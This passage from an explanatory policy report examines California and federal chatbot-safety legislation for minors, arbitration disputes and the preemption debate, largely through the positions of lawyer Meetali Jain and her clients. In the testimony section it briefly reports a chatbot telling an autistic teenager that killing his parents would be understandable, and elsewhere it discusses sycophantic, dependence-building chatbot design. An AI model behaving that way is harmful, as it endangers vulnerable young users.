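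The objection about teenagers' access is more serious. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association said companies could not comply without shutting out everyone under 18. It pointed out that ordinary weight-loss advice might encourage disordered eating in a user who had not disclosed an illness. It also asked how a chatbot barred from putting a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy should answer a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. Companies afraid of lawsuits might withdraw tutors and language tools that teenagers find useful.

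Supporters replied that the bill demanded only basic safety. Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that companies releasing companion chatbots to children should make them "safe by design". Companies could also arguably have kept teenage users by turning off memory across conversations for minors, because the ban covered only chatbots with all three listed features. OpenAI had announced in September 2025 that parents would be able to disable ChatGPT's memory. A chatbot without memory would be less useful for tutoring, but teenagers could still use it.

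Newsom was nevertheless right that the wording was risky. No company can be sure that its chatbot will never produce a forbidden reply, and at $25,000 per violation, some would have found it safer to exclude minors. The veto did not guarantee minors access either, since Character.AI announced sixteen days later that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s.

TechNet and its allies argued that special protections for minors would force companies to find out who was a minor, which is costly and intrudes on everyone's privacy. In July the Assembly committee replied that SB 243 required no such checks, because its notices went to all users. The September amendments weakened that answer by limiting several protections to users the operator "knows" are minors. Companies could still avoid collecting identity documents, but they also had a reason not to find out users' ages. AB 1064 proposed to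 stop companies from relying on not knowing users' ages from 2027, but it would intrude more on privacy.

Another California law, AB 1043, offers a partial solution. From 2027, parents can set a child's age bracket on a phone or computer, which then passes the bracket to apps without identifying the child. A developer that receives this signal is legally treated as knowing the user's age range, and can't avoid its duties by ignoring the signal. The system depends on parents entering the right age, and it does little when a child borrows an adult's device.

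### The 2026 ballot measure and SB 1119

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure with OpenAI, a company it had wanted AB 1064 to restrain. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have asked voters to rewrite the part of California law that SB 243 had created. Other child-safety and technology groups objected to its content and to how the two organisations had drafted it. An open letter in March was titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of loopholes and limits on enforcement. The sponsors halted the campaign, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The committee's account does not list the letter's signatories, so it does not show whether TJLP signed it.

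Lawmakers then used the measure as a starting point for two parallel bills, SB 1119, by Padilla, and AB 2023, by Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. The committee passed AB 2023 by 13 to 2. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026) also lists Bauer-Kahan and Wicks as authors of SB 1119. The Assembly passed that bill on 31 August, and Newsom signed it on 10 September.

SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Operators must also assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). OpenAI supported the law, saying it protected young people while preserving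 their access to useful tools.

In the June version of SB 1119, lawmakers tried to meet Newsom's objection by replacing AB 1064's ban on foreseeably dangerous chatbots with a list of precautions. A company that took them could keep serving teenagers. By default, a chatbot's memory of a child's conversations would last no more than 48 hours, and a child could use the chatbot for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent could change those settings. Operators also had to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies and stop chatbots from discouraging a child from confiding in an adult. The June version brought back independent audits and let harmed children sue. Public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

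These rules addressed more of Jain's five design features than SB 243 had, but the committee's July analysis does not list TJLP among the supporters or opponents. Industry groups repeated some of their earlier objections, including that nobody could define excessive sycophancy clearly enough for companies to comply. Some child advocates wanted the bill to go further. A teachers' union asked for an explicit ban on programming chatbots to simulate affection or friendship with children, and two other groups wanted to borrow from a New York bill that built on AB 1064.

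Under the June rules, the 15-year-old's conversation would have ended at midnight. If her account was linked to a parent's, the company would have had up to 12 hours to notify her family of a substantial risk, so the warning might not have arrived until the next morning. The rules would have barred the chatbot from claiming to be human, but they did not clearly bar it from telling her that it loved her.

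## What does she want from Congress, and why does she oppose overriding state laws?

On 16 September 2025, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the harm that chatbots do to children. Jain did not testify, but TJLP represented the families of three parents who did: Megan Garcia, Adam Raine's father Matthew, and a Texas mother who appeared as "Jane Doe". On federal law, Jain herself has published only a short endorsement of a liability bill and a longer statement against President Trump's attempt to override state AI laws. Her clients' requests and the papers she signed as their lawyer give some further evidence of her views.

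### What her clients asked for

Doe's autistic son began using Character.AI in 2023. She testified that he became paranoid, lost 20 pounds and cut himself, and that a chatbot told him killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. In *Testimony of A.F* (A.F., 2025), written under her initials, she asked Congress to require safety testing and independent certification before an AI product reaches the public, to make companies clearly liable for harm, and to protect families' right to sue in open court.

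Garcia made a more general request, urging senators to act as Congress had on tobacco, seat belts and unsafe toys, according to the transcript in *US Senate Hearing On ‘Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots’* (Lima-Strong, 2025). She also said she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages because Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets.

After the hearing, Senator Cory Booker sent the parents written questions. Jain and Matthew Bergman, her co-counsel, signed Doe's replies, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) published. Garcia's replies to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) repeat some passages from Doe's word for word, so the lawyers probably did much of the drafting. The positions are formally Doe's, but her replies are the most detailed document on federal chatbot rules with Jain's name on it.

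In the replies, Doe argues that developers already flag conversations that might infringe copyright, and could use the same tools to flag talk of suicide if the law gave them a reason to. Doe calls on companies to contact rescue services when a user is in crisis, and to tell a parent immediately if the accounts are linked. Doe would also bar a company from launching a chatbot unless it could show that the product does not "facilitate death and violence", and would require a recall of any that failed. That test would be as hard to meet as AB 1064's. Doe also demands that companies keep no information about users' mental health, which would make it harder to notice a child whose despair deepens over several weeks.

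### The arbitration dispute

Booker also asked about arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. Character.AI's terms of service required it. In March 2025 the company asked the Texas court to send Doe's case to an arbitrator, pointing out that her son had ticked a box accepting the terms when he opened an account in July 2023. Under those terms, the arbitrator would even decide whether the arbitration clause was valid. Doe told senators that the contract also capped the company's liability at $100.

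According to the replies Jain signed, the family agreed to arbitrate because if a judge had refused to order arbitration, the company could have appealed, which would have taken longer. The company then delayed paying the arbitrator's fees. It also made the boy answer its lawyers' questions under oath in a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, though they questioned him for no more than ten minutes. The arbitrator eventually decided that the arbitration clause did not bind him. In October 2025, after a ten-month delay, a federal magistrate judge lifted the stay on one child's claims, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

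The replies ask Congress to ban forced arbitration clauses in chatbot contracts. They concede that arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, but object that it is secret and that the loser cannot appeal. For children, a ban would mainly prevent delay, since most states already let minors escape contracts. The issue had already delayed Jain's clients by most of a year. A ban would matter more to adults, who usually cannot escape their contracts. It would have to come from Congress, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration clauses.

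### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act thirteen days after the hearing. Durbin had named the bill and described its main provision in his opening remarks, before any parent spoke, so TJLP gave its clients' testimony too much credit when it later said the testimony had led to the bill. But Durbin also said he still wanted to talk to Hawley about it, so the parents may have helped win a Republican sponsor.

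The bill would classify AI systems as products. That would settle, for claims under the new law, a question that Judge Conway answered only in part in *Garcia*, though companies could still raise the First Amendment. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists the grounds on which a developer would be liable:

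- a defective design
- a failure to warn of a danger
- a broken express warranty, such as a promise that the app is safe for 12-year-olds
- a product that was unreasonably dangerous or defective

A business that deploys someone else's AI system would share this liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach. For example, a family whose child was harmed by a small app built on a foreign company's model might be able to collect from the app's maker.

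Under the bill, injured people could sue in federal court, alone or as a class, and so could the US attorney general and state attorneys general. They would have four years from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and courts could extend that for minors. New suits could cover injuries from before the law passed. The bill would also void contract terms that waive a user's rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. The arbitration clause and the $100 cap that Doe described both look like such terms.

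States could still pass stronger protections in line with the bill's principles. It would override their laws only where the two conflicted.

The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* contains no design duties. According to a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, it does not prescribe steps a company must take and relies on the threat of lawsuits to make developers careful. It would therefore give Jain the liability she wants and leave the rules on features such as memory or sycophancy to other laws. The summary lists twelve endorsers, including TJLP, the main trial lawyers' association and Bergman's firm. Lawyers from the association and the firm would bring many of the suits.

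Garcia's case gives some support to Public Knowledge's suggestion that existing law may already cover these injuries, since it survived a motion to dismiss without any new statute. But that ruling came from one trial judge and did not bind other courts, and existing law did not keep Doe out of arbitration. A stronger objection is the bill's breadth. It defines an AI system to include software that uses statistical methods to make predictions or recommendations, so it would cover a spam filter or a route planner as well as a chatbot. Applying the bill to past injuries would also hold companies to a standard that Congress set after they released their designs, and families would still have to prove causation.

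Two more senators signed on in March 2026, but the bill has not advanced. In June, *AI LEAD Act* on the legislative tracker wtfvote.us still listed the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, when Durbin retires.

### The GUARD Act and the People-First Chatbot Act

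The GUARD Act has advanced further. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote it to ban AI companions for minors and require every companion to disclose that it is not human and has no professional credentials. It would also make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly offer minors a chatbot that engages in sexually explicit conduct or solicits suicide. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, according to the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved by Senate Judiciary*, and Blumenthal credited the parents who had testified. A House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), followed the Senate bill in April.

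Jain and TJLP do not appear to have taken a public position on the GUARD Act. Its ban would leave adults with largely the same product. Jain criticized Character.AI's own age limit partly for this, but she also called the limit a good first step, so she might support or oppose the bill.

Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced the People-First Chatbot Act on 9 July 2026. It would require companies to switch off harmful design features for minors and assess their chatbots every month for risks such as suicide, emotional dependence and compulsive use, according to *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026). Companies could not train AI on minors' conversations, or on adults' conversations without their consent. The bill would also allow injured users to sue.

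Three advocacy groups wrote the model bill behind Foushee's federal bill. More than 70 organisations backed the model bill in January, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). Its text, in Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), cites TJLP's suits against OpenAI. However, TJLP is not on Foushee's long list of endorsers, and no statement from Jain on the federal bill can be found. Neither this bill nor the GUARD Act looked likely to pass soon. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections.

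### Attempts to override state laws

While these bills waited, the White House and much of the technology industry were trying to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 to 1. By November, House leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank. That attempt also failed. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

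Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, three weeks before California's SB 243 was due to take effect. The order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal grants. It also directed two presidential advisers to propose a law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions that included child safety laws, according to DC Journal's *AI regulatory governance in 2026*. The exceptions applied only to the proposal to Congress, so the task force could still challenge child safety laws in court.

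Since then, proposals have differed in which powers they would take from states. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported. Depending on the wording, such a law could preempt the product liability claims on which TJLP's cases rest.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a narrower draft bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. California could probably still enforce SB 243's notice requirements, since they concern how a company runs its service. A rule against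 sycophancy would be more likely to be blocked, because a company might have to retrain its model to comply.

By September, senators were discussing a duty of care, the kind of broad duty Jain has said she favours. But this duty would cover catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and the draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Nobody had published a text. If it displaced state laws on every kind of AI harm, families could lose protections against emotional dependence in exchange for a federal duty on biological and nuclear threats. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

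### Jain's statement on the executive order

The Tech Justice Law Project published Jain's main statement on preemption, her response to the December order. She argued that states were addressing real injuries with "tailored, thoughtful regulations". AB 1064's findings show that her clients' cases had influenced legislators. But not every state AI law is tailored, and Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 two months earlier because he thought it too broad. The order also covered laws on subjects far from chatbots, so injuries to chatbot users could justify opposing only part of it.

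She then compared AI with health, banking, food and medicine, where the law balances business interests against the public good. The comparison supports regulation, but not necessarily by states. Federal agencies set many of the rules in those industries, and federal law sometimes blocks state claims. For example, patients usually cannot bring state product liability suits over the design of a high-risk medical device that the Food and Drug Administration has approved. TJLP itself has asked the agency to treat health chatbots as medical devices, which could prevent future plaintiffs from bringing some claims if the chatbots were classified as high-risk.

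For the same reason, Jain exaggerated when she said that the order would protect the industry's interests "in ways that no other industry gets to enjoy". Congress has also shielded gun makers from many lawsuits and vaccine makers from most. Her point is sounder if she means that AI companies would get protection without the federal review that device makers had to pass to get theirs.

Jain blamed the order on the industry's wish "to avoid any consequences". Technology companies did lobby for federal rules that would override state laws, with support from the White House's AI chief. But they may want a single set of rules rather than no regulation, and OpenAI later supported California's SB 1119.

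Her colleague Melodi Dinçer, TJLP's policy counsel, argued that executive orders cannot preempt state laws and that "only Congress can enact laws to do so". She was right that a president cannot cancel a state law by order. Before Trump signed the order, Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) likewise reported that the approach in a draft would have "far less teeth than legislation" and would face legal scrutiny. Federal agencies can sometimes override state law by regulation, but only with powers that Congress has given them, and courts can strike down state laws that violate the Constitution. The order sought court challenges to state laws and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider an AI disclosure standard that would override conflicting ones. It also used grants to put pressure on states. Dinçer was too quick to call the order symbolic, because a state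 that fears a lawsuit or needs the money may weaken a bill before any judge rules.

### The case for one national rule

A chatbot company serves users in every state. If one state requires it to keep conversations for auditors and another requires it to delete them, it has to run two versions of its product and work out where each user lives. OpenAI can afford that more easily than a start-up. A large state may also end up setting the rules for people elsewhere, who cannot vote its legislators out, because companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest law nationwide than to build separate versions.

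The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035 (S&P Global, 2025). The estimated savings come from cheaper procurement and from taxes on an AI-driven rise in productivity, so they depend on how much state laws would otherwise slow AI. A rule about how a chatbot talks to teenagers at night seems unlikely to account for much of that slowdown. Still, the preference for national rules extends well beyond the industry. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, which welcomed the defeat of preemption in December, said almost everyone agreed that federal regulation of AI was preferable to state regulation.

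### A federal floor and a moratorium

Jain backs a federal liability law and opposes federal preemption. These positions are compatible if the federal law sets a minimum and lets states go further. For example, if Congress set a minimum requirement that chatbots remind minors to take a break every four hours, California could still enforce SB 243, which requires a reminder every three.

| What Congress does | Reminder required in California | Reminder required in a state with no chatbot law | Could California tighten its rule? |
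|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a four-hour floor | Every three hours | Every four hours | Yes |
| Sets a four-hour rule that replaces state rules | Every four hours | Every four hours | No |
| Imposes a moratorium and no federal rule | None | None | Not until it expires |

The 15-year-old in the earlier example was online from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m. With the floor, California would still require a reminder at 2 a.m. If the federal rule replaced California's, the reminder would not be due until 3 a.m., after she had stopped. Under the moratorium, no reminder would be required.

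The argument for uniformity supports only the option in the middle row, which gives companies a single rule to follow. A moratorium gives them no rule. Supporters of a pause can reply that Congress needs time to write one, but companies that no longer face state laws have less reason to accept a federal law.

The AI LEAD Act would allow stronger state laws that are in line with its principles, so Jain can support it and oppose a moratorium without contradicting herself. But she gives up uniformity, because companies would have to follow both the federal law and any stronger state laws. They could also dispute which state laws were in line with the bill's principles. An outright ban on chatbots for minors, for example, might not be.

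Her appeal to the states' right to govern themselves is harder to reconcile with the AI LEAD Act. She accused the White House and the industry of "trampling the ability of state officials to represent their constituents' best interests". Yet the bill would let states be stricter than Congress but not more lenient, and Jain does not appear to have addressed that difference in public. If a state tried to attract AI companies by shielding them from lawsuits when they followed a safety code, the federal law would override that shield, even if the state's voters supported it.
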